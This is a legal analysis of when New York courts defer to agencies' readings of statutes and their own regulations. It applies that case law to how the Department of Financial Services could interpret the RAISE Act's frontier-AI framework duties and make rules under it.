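A New York court first decides what kind of question is in dispute. If answering it takes knowledge of how an industry or a government program works, or an evaluation of facts, the court accepts the agency's reading unless it is irrational or unreasonable. If the answer depends only on reading the statute, the court decides for itself and owes the agency no deference. A court can therefore defer to an agency's reading of one term in a statute but not to its reading of another.

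New York's highest court is the Court of Appeals. Below it is the Appellate Division, which has four regional departments. The Supreme Court, despite its name, is a trial court. Many lawsuits against state agencies go through the Third Department, which sits in Albany.

### Eight hundred dollars or a thousand

The test for when New York courts defer comes from a dispute over car insurance. In April 1977 a car hit Otto Kurcsics while he was riding a motorcycle, and he lost $1,400 a month in wages. New York's no-fault law covered lost earnings "up to one thousand dollars per month" and subtracted 20 percent of lost earnings, because accident victims pay no income tax on the benefits. The two sides disagreed about whether to apply the $1,000 cap or the 20 percent deduction first.

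The insurer applied the $1,000 limit first, then subtracted 20 percent and paid $800. Kurcsics wanted to subtract 20 percent from his actual loss first, leaving $1,120, and then apply the limit, which would give him $1,000. A 1974 regulation by the state's Superintendent of Insurance supported the insurer. The Superintendent headed the Insurance Department, a predecessor of today's DFS.

Writing for the majority in *Kurcsics v. Merchants Mutual Insurance* (1980), Jasen agreed with Kurcsics. He reasoned that the $1,000 limit was not part of the definition of lost earnings and that a legislature that wanted an $800 limit would have written one. On the weight due to the Superintendent's view, he wrote that courts defer to an agency when its reading involves "knowledge and understanding of underlying operational practices" or an evaluation of facts. When the question is one of "pure statutory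 reading and analysis", the agency has little special competence, so its interpretive regulation gets "much less weight". A regulation that contradicts the statute's clear wording gets no weight.

Judge Gabrielli dissented because he thought the majority had invented a new rule. Until then, he said, the court had upheld an agency's regulation unless it was essentially arbitrary. He also argued that the legislature had put the Superintendent in charge of a complicated set of provisions and had left the Superintendent's reading in place when it revised the no-fault law in 1977. Jasen answered that nobody had pointed out the conflict to legislators at the time.

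Gabrielli's main complaint was that the majority would not admit that the statute could reasonably be read either way. The test has a weakness here, because a judge is supposed to decide whether to defer first, but that decision can depend on what the judge already thinks the statute means. A judge who finds the wording clear will tend to see a pure question of interpretation, while one who finds it ambiguous will see more room for the agency's expertise.

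The Superintendent was not a party to the lawsuit, which was between an injured man and a private insurer. The test therefore applies whenever a court interprets a statute that an agency has already interpreted, including in a suit for a penalty.

### From less weight to none

In 1984 David Gruber resigned from a research job with New York City's health department to become a hospital resident. He fell ill within days, never went back, and claimed unemployment benefits. State law denies benefits to people who voluntarily left their "last employment" without good cause. Gruber's claim depended on whether that term included the hospital job, which unemployment insurance didn't cover. If it did, he qualified, because he had left through illness. Otherwise his last employment was the city job, which he had left by choice.

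The state's Unemployment Insurance Appeal Board counted the hospital job. Titone (1996), in *Claim of Gruber*, began by quoting a 1988 decision that gives an agency's reading "varying degrees of judicial deference", depending on how far the reading relies on the special competence that the agency "is presumed to have developed" by administering the statute. He then treated the meaning of "last employment" as a question of law on which judges "need not accord any deference", and the court ruled against Gruber. The court could choose between the two definitions without the Board's experience in handling unemployment claims.

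In practice, *Gruber* sharpened the difference between the two kinds of question, although the phrase "varying degrees" suggests a sliding scale. Jasen had allowed an agency's view some weight even on a pure question of statutory interpretation. "Need not" means that a judge may still consider the agency's view on such a question but no longer has to.

When a New York court owes an agency deference, it upholds the agency's reading if that reading is rational and consistent with the statute's plain language. California courts do not give an interpretive rule that much deference, no matter how expert the agency is.

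### The Attorney General's reading in *Wang*

Attorney General Letitia James, who will enforce the RAISE Act, interpreted a statute in a case about a doctor. A surgeon under contract with the state prison system took a biopsy from a lump in an incarcerated man's armpit. Dr. Jun Wang, who directed the pathology department at the hospital where the surgeon operated, examined the sample and concluded that the lump was benign. About a year later the man learned he had Hodgkin's lymphoma. He sued the hospital, which brought Wang into the lawsuit.

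Wang asked the state to defend him and cover any damages. A statute gives that protection to licensed professionals who treat incarcerated people while "acting at the request of" the prison department. James refused because she read the statute to require an express request for a particular provider's services, and the department had never asked for Wang's. Wang argued that the protection should extend to any service that was a necessary part of a procedure the department had approved.

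In *Matter of Jun Wang v. Letitia James*, the trial court and the Appellate Division deferred to the Attorney General's reading of the statute. Judge Cannataro wrote for a unanimous Court of Appeals in December 2023 that they should not have. Deciding whether someone acted "at the request of" the department required no specialized knowledge, so the court interpreted the statute itself.

The trial court had also deferred because the case involved the "specific application of a broad statutory term". Cannataro acknowledged in a footnote that his court had used this ground before, but wrote that it had "rarely done so" since *Kurcsics*. Apart from one 2006 decision, he could find only a tax case, and tax officials need expertise to fit accounting records into the wording of the tax law. He did not overrule the earlier decisions, but a state lawyer can no longer expect deference just because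 a term is broad. This matters for the RAISE Act, which is full of broad terms.

James won anyway, because the court thought Wang's reading would delete the words "at the request of" from the statute and make the state responsible for doctors it had never dealt with and whose risks it had no chance to assess. Cannataro settled the statute's meaning first, and only then added that James's refusal was not irrational or arbitrary, which is the usual test for an individual agency decision.

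James got no deference even though it was her job to decide which professionals the state would defend. In a RAISE Act case, she would be suing for money under a statute that another office administers, so her claim to deference on an ordinary phrase would be even weaker.

### Glaziers doing ironwork

Five years earlier, the same court had deferred to an agency's reading of two words that look just as ordinary. Contractors on public construction projects must pay the prevailing wage for each trade, but they may pay apprentices less. The statute lets apprentices "work as such" only if they are registered in an approved program. Glazier apprentices often help install curtain wall, the glass outer covering of a building. The state Department of Labor classifies fitting the glass as glaziers' work and fitting some of the metal frames as ironwork.

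The department maintained that a glazier apprentice who did ironwork had to receive an ironworker's full wage. A union, several glass contractors and others sued, arguing that an apprentice registered in an approved program was working "as such", whatever the task. The contractors said they would not hire apprentices for those tasks at full wages, so the apprentices lost training.

Fahey (2018), writing for six of the seven judges in *International Union of Painters & Allied Trades, Dist. Council No. 4*, said the statute's phrase "as such" could mean working as an apprentice in any trade or only in one's own. Neither the text nor the legislative history settled which, and the court could not choose sensibly without understanding how the trades operate. It therefore asked only whether the department's narrower reading was rational. The court held that it was, because a contractor who could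 pay apprentice wages for any work would have a reason to use glazier apprentices as cheap ironworkers.

Judge Garcia, dissenting, thought "as such" plainly meant "as apprentices". He accepted that the department knew better than any judge which tasks are ironwork and what a glazier should learn. But nobody disputed those points, and he did not think they helped interpret the sentence. He also noted that neighbouring provisions say "in the same trade or occupation", so the legislature knew how to limit a rule to one trade.

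The best explanation of the difference between the two cases is what a judge needs to know to choose between the readings. In *Painters*, the choice depended on how contractors assign work and what apprentices learn from it, while in *Wang* it depended on what it means to request something. Judges Rivera and Wilson joined both opinions, so at least those two must have thought the cases were consistent.

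One possible objection to this explanation is that the meaning of "request" depends on how prisons arrange outside medical care, which is an operational practice. The Attorney General was perhaps the wrong official to make that argument, because she does not run the prisons. The court might have found the question harder if the prison department had interpreted the phrase.

### Is New York abandoning deference?

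In *Chevron Doctrine Overruled*, a tax consultant's column, McCoy (2024) says the trend in New York is to avoid deferring to state agencies altogether. His main example is a February 2024 ruling about a wine company that owned a New York vineyard and hired a contractor to run it. The company wanted a zero percent tax rate for manufacturers. The tax department said in a memorandum that work done by a contractor did not count, but an administrative law judge gave the memorandum no deference and ruled for the company.

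That is weak evidence because the judge worked for the state's Division of Tax Appeals, not a court, and he found the statute's meaning plain. McCoy himself asks whether the ruling means deference is dead in New York and answers "Maybe not."

The Third Department's recent decisions give the claim more support. *In re Charter Communications, Inc*, a December 2025 decision reproduced on FindLaw, concerned a cable company's claim to a lower tax rate. The rate was available to an emerging technology company "located in New York", but some corporations in the cable company's combined group were located elsewhere. The tax authorities assessed about $7.8 million. The court quoted the "varying degrees" sentence from *Gruber*, then simply classified the question as pure statutory interpretation and considered it without deference. It still agreed with the authorities, because the statute gave the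 rate to a "taxpayer", which meant each corporation, not the group.

By contrast, the Appellate Division, Third Department, rejected an agency's reading in *In re Clean Air Coalition of Western New York, Inc*, from May 2026. New York's climate law requires agencies to consider greenhouse gas limits before issuing "administrative approvals". When a cryptocurrency company wanted to buy a gas-fired power plant, the state's Public Service Commission ruled that the sale needed no further review, and it maintained that such a ruling was not an approval. The court pointed out that the sale could not go ahead without the Commission's written consent and that the ruling had the effect of giving it. The Commission had reviewed such sales lightly since 1994, but that practice did not help its case because the court found its reading contrary to the climate law's plain language.

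In other cases, New York courts have deferred to the agency. In December 2023, a week before *Wang*, the Third Department decided *Matter of Saratoga Economic Dev. Corp* (Ceresia, 2023), a case about a nonprofit that promoted business in Saratoga County. The state's Authorities Budget Office had decided that the nonprofit was "affiliated with, sponsored by, or created by" local government and so had to follow public disclosure rules. The court deferred for three reasons: the terms were broad, applying them required a technical understanding of the nonprofit's finances and business practices, and the legislature had given the office wide authority to interpret the law and make regulations under it. *Wang* has since weakened the first reason but did not discuss the third, which is the most useful to the DFS office.

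In December 2025 the Second Department wrote that courts must uphold an agency's interpretation of the statutes it administers "if reasonable". The passage, quoted in New York Civil Practice (2025), comes from a case involving the state housing agency and makes no exception for pure questions of statutory interpretation. Taken literally, it is hard to reconcile with *Wang*, but state lawyers will quote it. Courts also still defer to agencies' readings of their own regulations, as Polster and Mann (2025) observed in *No-Fault Regulations* after the Court of Appeals deferred to DFS in November 2025.

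The table includes one older Third Department case, from 2015. After Hurricane Sandy, the state's budget director approved overtime for employees who normally got none, but only for hours beyond 47.5 a week. The employees' side argued that their "normal workweek" was 40 hours. According to New York Appellate Digest's *Appellate Court Defers to Agency Interpretation of a Statute* (2015), the court deferred because no law defined the phrase for these employees and the director knew the state's employment practices.

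| Words in dispute | Interpreter | Did the court defer? | Did the agency's reading win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "up to one thousand dollars per month" (1980) | Superintendent of Insurance | No | No |
| "last employment" (1996) | Unemployment Insurance Appeal Board | No | No |
| "normal workweek" (2015) | Budget director | Yes | Yes |
| "work as such" (2018) | Department of Labor | Yes | Yes |
| "affiliated with, sponsored by, or created by" (2023) | Authorities Budget Office | Yes | Yes |
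| "at the request of" (2023) | Attorney General | No | Yes |
| "taxpayer" (2025) | Tax authorities | No | Yes |
| "administrative approvals" (2026) | Public Service Commission | No | No |

Eight cases are too few to measure a trend, but they suggest that the Court of Appeals has narrowed one route to deference, the one for broad terms, rather than abandoned deference altogether. New York courts were already refusing deference on pure questions of statutory interpretation in 1980 and were still granting it on technical questions in 2023. The agency won every case in which the court deferred and two of the five in which it didn't, so how the court classifies the question seems to matter a good deal but doesn't always decide the result.

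### Sorting compared with weighing

In New York, who has the final say on a statute's meaning depends largely on whether the agency knows something useful that the court does not. California judges also consider this, but under *Yamaha* it is only one factor.

California courts would have analysed the New York cases differently. The Superintendent adopted his insurance regulation within about a year of the no-fault law and kept to it, and the legislature revised the law without changing the regulation. A California judge would have counted all of that in his favour, even on a question of pure statutory interpretation. The Department of Labor posted its position on apprentices on its website. Fahey quoted the web page and deferred without discussing how carefully officials had considered the point or whether the public had commented. In California, those questions would have affected how much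 weight the position received, and the web page might have been void as an underground regulation.

An agency is therefore better off in California if it has a careful, long-held view of an ordinary word, and better off in New York if it has a hasty but rational view of a technical term. Bloomberg Law's *California Was Decades Ahead of Loper Bright on Agency Deference* notes that California's approach is reputed to be a "weak" form of deference, but that empirical research suggests it can have a substantial effect.

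Judges disagree about which of New York's two main categories a case belongs in, so the state's method is less predictable than it looks. In the apprentice case, the trial court deferred, the Appellate Division refused to, and the Court of Appeals deferred. In *Wang*, two courts deferred and the third said they should not have. A company may have to litigate to the state's highest court to learn which standard applies to it.

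### Three terms in the RAISE Act

Of the act's open terms, "extensively internally" is the one a court could most plausibly call technical. A developer must review its risk assessments before using a model that way. Suppose the DFS office decides that use is extensive once a model runs more than a tenth of the company's internal research tasks. To judge whether that threshold is reasonable, a court would need to know how developers use unreleased models and when internal use becomes risky. Those questions concern operational practices, as in *Painters*, and the one-tenth threshold resembles the 47.5-hour workweek.

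The developer would reply that "extensively" is an everyday adverb and that the office had written a number into the statute. It could add that the office has little experience with such a new act. That argument might fail, because Titone referred to competence that an agency "is presumed" to have developed, so a new office might not have to prove its expertise. But it would be odd to presume that an office had developed competence by administering a law that had only just taken effect.

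The word "material" in the definition of catastrophic risk raises two questions. The first is whether it refers only to how likely a disaster is, or also to how bad it would be. A court would probably decide this without deferring to the agency, because the answer depends on what the legislature meant and judges interpret "material" in many other laws. The second is whether a particular model's chance of helping someone build a biological weapon is high enough to be material. Answering that requires evaluating test results and drawing inferences from them, and New York courts defer to agencies on that kind of work.

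The parties would then argue about which question the office had answered. If the office announced that any risk above one in a thousand is material, it would say it had drawn an inference from incident data, while the developer would say the office had defined a word. *Saratoga* supports the office's position because the Third Department treated the application of a broad term as a reason to defer. The footnote in *Wang* supports the developer's position.

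The act requires a framework to address each subject "in detail". That phrase looks ordinary, because a judge can read the published document and decide whether it is detailed. The office could argue that a description is detailed enough only if an outside expert could use it to check the company's work, and that officials who have compared every developer's framework know best what such an expert needs. This argument is somewhat convincing for a subject like the security of unreleased models. It is much less convincing for a one-sentence promise to consult outside experts when useful, because a judge can see without an AI specialist's help that the sentence contains no details.

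## What the RAISE Act lets New York's Department of Financial Services decide

Unlike OES, the DFS office has a general power to make rules, so it can set by rule what "in detail" requires instead of only offering a court its opinion. In a penalty case, a judge must apply a valid rule even if the judge would have required less of developers without it.

DFS gets this power from the amending bill, S. 8828. The bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the article the legislature passed in 2025 and replaces it with one that puts an office within DFS in charge of implementing the act. The office reports to the Superintendent of Financial Services, who runs the department.

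### The office's work and the Attorney General's

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York until it has filed a disclosure statement with the office and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, its major owners, three contact people and anything else the office requires. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially. The act gives the office no power to reject a developer whose safety practices it considers poor, so the requirement is a form of registration rather than licensing.

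The office also receives reports of critical safety incidents, which developers must file within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. California allows 15 days. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if the office agrees to it. The office could therefore refuse a developer that wanted to report once a year, whereas in California the developer could argue with the Office of Emergency Services (OES) about what "reasonable" means.

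New York's office can share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. New York's Attorney General may therefore see evidence that California's might not receive under SB 53. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange such reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

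Like OES, the office may designate a federal incident-reporting standard that developers can follow instead of the state's. A federal standard with a 15-day deadline would probably be too lenient to qualify in New York. Developers that choose the federal standard must send the office copies of their federal incident reports, so the office would keep learning about incidents after a designation.

The legislature divided enforcement between the office and the Attorney General.

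| Violation by a large developer | Who acts | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Operating without a disclosure statement, or filing a false one | The office, after notice and a hearing | $1,000 a day |
| Not paying an assessment on time | The office, after notice and a hearing | The amount owed |
| Not publishing or sending a "compliant document" | The Attorney General, by suing | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
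| Not reporting a critical safety incident | The Attorney General, by suing | The same |
| Making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the framework | The Attorney General, by suing | The same |
| Breaking its own framework | The Attorney General, by suing | The same |

The two sets of penalties can overlap. The office could fine a developer $100,000 for operating for 100 days without a disclosure statement. The Attorney General could then argue that the missing statement was also a document the developer had failed to send, and ask a court for up to $1 million more. The act allows both penalties because the office's fines are "in addition to any other penalty".

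The office will have to interpret the act in its own hearings. For instance, the daily fine applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines, though it does define "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". The legislature probably meant a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer. A developer could challenge the fine in an Article 78 proceeding, New York's usual procedure for contesting an agency's decision. The judge would probably treat the phrase's meaning as a question of pure statutory reading and decide it without deferring to the office.

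The DFS office cannot fine a developer for a deficient framework. That job belongs to Attorney General Letitia James and her new enforcement team, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit. According to EconoTimes, the unit will also develop policy proposals. It may form its own view of what a framework must contain before DFS adopts a rule.

### The rulemaking clause

Section 1429 of the act authorizes the office "to adopt rules and regulations to implement the provisions of this article as needed". This covers the framework duties, because they are in section 1421 of the same article and the legislature made no exception for them. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's authority as broad.

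Under the same clause, the office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it decides that they would promote safety and transparency in line with the act's purpose. The legislature's examples include requiring information from the period after a critical safety incident and requiring developers to send the office their frameworks, which they currently only have to publish.

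The section is titled "Rulemaking authority", and there would be little point in letting an office consider requirements it could never impose, so a developer would have a weak argument that "consider" does not mean "adopt". A better argument is that the sentence mentions only reporting and publication. When legislators thought about what DFS might add to the act, they thought about information, not about how companies should test or control their models.

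Both sentences matter for a rule about frameworks. If DFS required every framework to name the events that trigger outside evaluation, the rule would implement an existing duty. The act already requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the use of third parties, and the rule would settle how much detail is enough. If DFS added an eleventh subject to the ten that a framework must cover, it would need the sentence on additional publication requirements. If it ordered developers to hire an outside evaluator before releasing any model, neither sentence would clearly authorize the rule, because the act requires developers to explain how they use outside evaluators but doesn't require them to use any.

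The penalty provisions support the same distinction. They do not list breaching a DFS regulation as a violation. James could still enforce a rule on what frameworks must contain, because a framework that omits required content is not a "compliant document". She would have more trouble enforcing a rule on how a developer must behave, unless the developer had also promised that behaviour in its framework.

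DFS appears not to have proposed or adopted any rule under the act by early December 2026. In September, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported that Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had led compliance at an AI security company, would become the office's deputy director and oversee the law's rollout. Neither that article nor EconoTimes's coverage of the registration portal's opening in November mentions a draft regulation. Unless DFS acts quickly, developers will have little beyond the statute to guide them when it takes effect on January 1.

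### How DFS would make a rule

The State Administrative Procedure Act (SAPA) governs rulemaking in New York. An agency ordinarily publishes notice of a proposed rule in the *State Register*, the state's weekly bulletin of rulemaking, and gives the public at least 60 days to comment. It must assess the comments in writing. If it substantially revises the proposal, it must publish the new version and take comments again.

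The New York Appellate Division's 2021 opinion in *Independent Insurance Agents and Brokers of NY, Inc* describes how DFS amended its regulation on insurance advice. The department took comments on a draft, published a revised proposal in May 2018, took more comments, and published the final amendment on August 1, 2018.

SAPA also requires the agency to explain the rule's likely effects:

- It must give its best estimate of the costs.
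- If the rule goes beyond minimum federal standards on the same subject, it must explain why.
- It must consider ways to limit the harm to small businesses.

Insurance agents and brokers argued that DFS had violated all three requirements. The Court of Appeals rejected each argument in 2022 in *Matter of Independent Insurance Agents and Brokers of New York, Inc*. DFS had given no dollar figure for costs, but it had predicted that they would be minimal because companies could adapt their existing procedures. It had also dismissed a trade group's estimate of $5 million to $10 million as too high. Judge Singas held that this was enough, since SAPA requires only substantial compliance and a best estimate need not be a number.

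That fairly lenient standard would help DFS here. The cost of a framework rule to OpenAI or Anthropic would be hard to predict, but the department could probably satisfy a court by explaining which documents developers already have and what they would need to add. It would have to say little about small businesses, because the framework duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It would have to consider small businesses more carefully in a rule on incident reports, since smaller frontier developers must report incidents too.

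SAPA exempts interpretive statements with no legal effect of their own from notice and comment, so the DFS office can publish an FAQ answer on what "in detail" means without going through that process. A similar answer from OES would probably be void as an underground regulation. The DFS answer would not bind a court, and its weight would depend on whether the court saw the meaning of "in detail" as a question that takes expertise or one of pure statutory reading, the distinction drawn in *Kurcsics* and *Gruber*.

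### The smoking code in *Boreali*

A New York agency can follow every required procedure and still lose in court because it made a policy choice that belongs to the legislature. The Court of Appeals developed this limit in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987) and called that case "the touchstone" for such disputes in *Matter of NYC C.L.A.S.H.* (2016).

In 1975 New York restricted smoking in libraries, museums, theatres and public transportation. Legislators then introduced about 40 bills on the subject, but none passed both houses. In 1987 the state's Public Health Council used its statutory power to deal with any matter affecting public health to ban smoking in schools, hospitals, shops, banks, taxis and many other indoor places. Restaurants with more than 50 seats had to provide nonsmoking areas. The Council exempted bars, small restaurants, hotel rooms and conventions, and it offered waivers to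 businesses that could show financial hardship.

Judge Titone, who later wrote *Gruber*, accepted that the rules would protect nonsmokers and that the legislature had validly given the Council broad power. He struck down the whole code anyway. Four considerations, none of them sufficient by itself, persuaded him that the Council had crossed the line between making rules and legislating:

- **Trade-offs.** The Council had weighed health against economic cost, and the legislature had given it no guidance on how to do so. The exemption for bars, for example, had no basis in health.
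- **A clean slate.** It had written a comprehensive code of its own instead of filling in the details of a policy that the legislature had chosen.
- **Legislative deadlock.** Legislators had repeatedly tried to agree on the subject and failed.
- **Expertise.** Officials had not needed any technical knowledge of health to draw up a list of places where people could not smoke.

Courts don't simply tally these considerations. Singas described them as flexible and said that others can matter too. This leaves judges a good deal of room, especially on trade-offs, because nearly every regulation involves some compromise between benefits and costs. Titone acknowledged that, but objected that the Council had decided for itself how much health the state should give up to spare certain businesses.

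### DFS's rule on insurance advice

The 2022 insurance case is the closest precedent for a DFS rule about AI frameworks, because the department had used a regulation to define a vague standard. Its original regulation, finalized in 2013, required people who sold annuities (contracts under which an insurer makes regular payments, often during retirement) to recommend only "suitable" ones. DFS had not defined "suitable", and it found that the industry disagreed about its meaning.

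In 2018 the department added a definition and extended the regulation to life insurance. It also required sellers to act in the customer's "best interest", which in practice meant collecting information about the customer's finances and needs, recommending only suitable products, and ignoring the seller's commission.

The agents and brokers argued that DFS had made its own policy. Singas, writing for a unanimous court, applied the *Boreali* considerations and disagreed. The legislature had authorized DFS to set "professional standards of conduct" for insurance sellers and had listed goals that included honesty, transparency and fair business practices, and the regulation filled in the details. DFS had relied on years of experience with the earlier version, and no bill proposing the same changes had failed.

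After finding the rule within the department's authority, the court asked only whether it had a rational basis. A challenger must show that the regulation is "so lacking in reason" that it is essentially arbitrary. Singas thought the agents and brokers really objected to the department's policy, which was not a ground for overturning the rule.

The challengers had persuaded the Appellate Division that the regulation was unconstitutionally vague, but Singas also rejected that argument. She noted that DFS had deliberately left "materiality" and "complexity" undefined so that sellers would collect more information for larger or more complicated purchases. The regulation still specified what kinds of information to collect. DFS could therefore write a flexible rule about AI risk without defining every word, as long as developers could tell what the rule was about.

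### A minimum-content rule for AI frameworks

Suppose DFS adopts a regulation requiring a framework to state, for each of the ten statutory subjects, what the developer will do, who is responsible and what events trigger the commitment. For outside evaluation, the developer would have to name the events after which it will call in an evaluator, but it could choose those events.

The legislature has already chosen the ten subjects, required detail on each, and found that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective" disclosures. Developers write their frameworks in different ways, so a DFS rule setting a common minimum would help people compare them. The rule would still leave the choice of safety measures to the companies, as the legislature did.

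DFS would have more trouble if it began making exceptions. For example, it might excuse developers with revenue below $2 billion because compliance would make them less competitive. The act does not specify how DFS should weigh competitiveness against the risk of a catastrophe, and the exception would closely resemble the Council's exemption for bars. An exception based on low risk would be legally safer, because the legislature called in its findings for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

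The legislative history seems to help DFS, though it is open to argument. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the act or replace its whole text with California's. She and Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, then agreed on a version that took much of its text from California but kept several of New York's provisions. A developer would argue that the state had settled for California's approach, in which companies decide what to write. But unlike the legislators in *Boreali*, who had failed to agree on anything, these legislators passed a law that included the words "in detail" and a general rulemaking power, neither of which is in SB 53. The same history would hurt DFS if it tried to restore a requirement that legislators had passed in 2025 and then removed.

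DFS is weakest on expertise. It had administered its insurance regulation for years before amending it, but it won't receive its first mandatory AI incident reports until 2027. The Public Health Council had a different problem, because its smoking code required no expertise. What an outside evaluator needs to know about a developer's tests is a technical question, and DFS could hold hearings and consult evaluators before answering it. It would still be better able to answer after reading a year of incident reports and risk summaries.

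A court would probably uphold this regulation. The insurance case supports it, but in that case the legislature had expressly authorized DFS to regulate how insurance sellers behave, while the RAISE Act mostly requires developers to disclose how they have chosen to behave. The case therefore supports rules about what a framework contains much better than rules about what a developer does. The table compares some rules DFS might consider.

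| Possible DFS rule | Source of authority | Likely result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must send their frameworks to the office | Listed in the rulemaking clause | Almost certainly valid |
| Frameworks must name the events that trigger outside evaluation | Power to implement the duty to describe "in detail" | Probably valid |
| Frameworks must cover an eleventh subject, such as the risk from copies of a model that others have altered | Power over additional publication requirements | Arguable, and stronger if the subject concerns catastrophic risk |
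| Developers must hire an outside evaluator before each release | None that is clear | Probably invalid |
| Developers must be able to shut down any model on the state's order | None that is clear | Almost certainly invalid |

Politicians are already debating the last of these. Hochul said in September that the state could look into safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", according to Spangler, and two members of Congress have proposed a federal bill that would require one. Deciding whether to require a kill switch means choosing between safety and the reliability of services that people depend on. Under *Boreali*, New York's legislature would have to make that choice.

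A developer might avoid *Boreali* by arguing only that the regulation misreads the words "in detail". It could cite *Kurcsics*, but the court there thought the insurance regulation contradicted the statute. The words "in detail" do not rule out naming trigger events, and because they can mean more or less detail, they leave room for a rule that sets how much is required.

### When DFS interprets its own rule

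New York courts defer more readily when an agency interprets its own regulation. They generally accept the agency's reading if it is rational and within the agency's area of expertise. In *Andryeyeva v. New York Health Care, Inc.* (2019), the Court of Appeals deferred to the Department of Labor, which had read its own wage order to let employers pay home care aides for only 13 hours of a 24-hour shift if the aides got the required breaks for sleep and meals.

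The New York Court of Appeals deferred to the Department of Financial Services on November 24, 2025, in *Government Employees Insurance Company v. Igor Mayzenberg*. The case arose under the no-fault law, which makes car insurers pay up to $50,000 for an accident victim's medical care and other losses, regardless of who caused the accident. The care provider usually bills the insurer directly. Under a 2001 regulation, an insurer need not pay a provider who fails to meet any "licensing requirement necessary to perform such service".

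Igor Mayzenberg, a licensed acupuncturist, paid about $390,000 for patient referrals, which is professional misconduct in New York. He and his companies billed the insurer GEICO for nearly $4.9 million. GEICO refused to pay and sued in federal court, arguing that a provider who buys referrals fails to meet a licensing requirement. GEICO won in the trial court, but the federal appeals court was unsure what the state's regulation meant, so it asked New York's highest court.

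DFS, which was not a party, filed a brief arguing that a "licensing requirement" is something a person must satisfy to get a licence, and that misconduct by a licensed provider counts only after state regulators have suspended or revoked the licence. Judge Rivera, joined by five other judges, agreed. She reasoned that no one automatically loses a licence for misconduct, and that the state's education law leaves professional discipline to the Board of Regents. If insurers could refuse payment whenever they suspected misconduct, they could delay claims over minor lapses, such as not wearing a name badge. She called DFS's reading rational and entitled to deference. The federal court then vacated GEICO's victory, according to Insurance Business's *Second Circuit vacates GEICO win in no-fault kickback fight*.

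Chief Judge Wilson dissented. He thought the department had reversed itself. In briefs in two earlier cases, it had urged the court to let insurers refuse payment when unlicensed people controlled a medical business or took its profits, because such arrangements lead to fraud. Wilson thought paying for referrals was at least as dangerous. He also objected that the department did not make its view on this issue known until it filed its brief in July 2025, years after the lawsuit began.

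Rivera replied that the department had distinguished misconduct from licensing in a brief two decades earlier. According to Wilson, that passage was about trivial matters such as a doctor's unpaid child support, which the department had contrasted with rules meant to prevent fraud. His account is detailed, and Rivera didn't answer it directly. But her result didn't depend on the brief, because she had already concluded that the department's reading "fully aligns with ordinary rules of construction".

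This makes it hard to tell how much the deference mattered. Rivera might well have read the regulation the same way without it. Still, her approach differs from the court's approach to statutes. In *Wang*, Cannataro refused to defer to the Attorney General on the meaning of "at the request of". Two years later, Cannataro joined Rivera's opinion deferring to DFS on "licensing requirement", a phrase that looks no more technical. The best explanation is that DFS wrote the regulation in *Mayzenberg*, while the legislature wrote the statute in *Wang*.

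This principle is closer to the federal doctrine in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), which governs agencies' readings of their own regulations, than to *Chevron*, which concerned their readings of statutes. Polster and Mann's description of it as New York's equivalent of *Chevron* is therefore a loose comparison.

### Writing a rule and interpreting it later

DFS could use this principle to gain influence over the framework duties. It could first issue a regulation requiring developers to describe outside evaluation "specifically enough for a qualified outsider to check compliance". It could later publish a bulletin saying that a framework is specific enough only if it names the events that trigger an evaluation.

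The developer whose framework promises to use outside experts when useful would then have a hard time in court. If DFS had issued only the bulletin, a judge might well decide what the legislature meant by "in detail" without deferring to DFS. With the regulation in place, the judge would ask whether DFS had read its own regulation rationally. DFS's reading would plainly be rational, because an outsider cannot check whether a company kept a promise that depends entirely on the company's judgment.

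DFS already uses a similar method with financial companies. Its cybersecurity regulation requires banks and insurers to keep their risk assessments up to date. In September 2026, DFS told them that the launch of powerful new AI models can make an update necessary, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*. DFS did not have to amend the regulation to respond to the new models.

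This flexibility is useful in a field where a detailed rule can go out of date within months. But it could also let an agency adopt a vague regulation after public comment and then put all the controversial content in a later bulletin, on which nobody can comment. Judge Garcia made this objection in his *Andryeyeva* dissent, arguing that the Department of Labor had revised its rules "under the guise of interpreting a regulation".

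DFS could not obtain deference just by copying the words "in detail" from the act into a regulation, because it would still be interpreting the legislature's words. In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), the US Supreme Court refused to defer to a federal agency that had done this. The decision doesn't bind New York courts on state law, but its reasoning applies equally well here. DFS also cannot use a bulletin to impose a requirement that would be invalid in the regulation itself. If the act does not let DFS require outside evaluations, DFS can't read that requirement into the words "check compliance".

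Courts may also defer less to a reading that DFS invents for a lawsuit, although New York law is unsettled on this. Under *Kisor*, federal courts defer only to an agency's "fair and considered judgment", not to a convenient litigating position. Wilson admitted that New York has no comparable doctrine yet, but he cited a 2022 decision in which the Third Department refused deference for that reason. The *Mayzenberg* majority did not reject the principle, and Rivera answered that DFS's view was old and that the department was not a party. In a RAISE Act suit the state would be the plaintiff, and a developer could fairly call a new DFS reading a litigating position even though James, not DFS, had brought the case.

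James could not claim this deference for her own reading, because her office would not have written the regulation. She would need DFS to support her reading. If DFS had given developers a more lenient one, they would cite it against her.

DFS would also have to explain any departure from its own precedent on essentially the same facts, because the Court of Appeals has treated unexplained departures by agencies as arbitrary since 1985. Wilson wanted to apply that rule to interpretations too, while Rivera thought it covered only formal decisions. On either view, the rule would cover the office's fines for missing or false disclosure statements. If the office excused one developer's late filing and fined another for the same delay, it would have to explain the difference.

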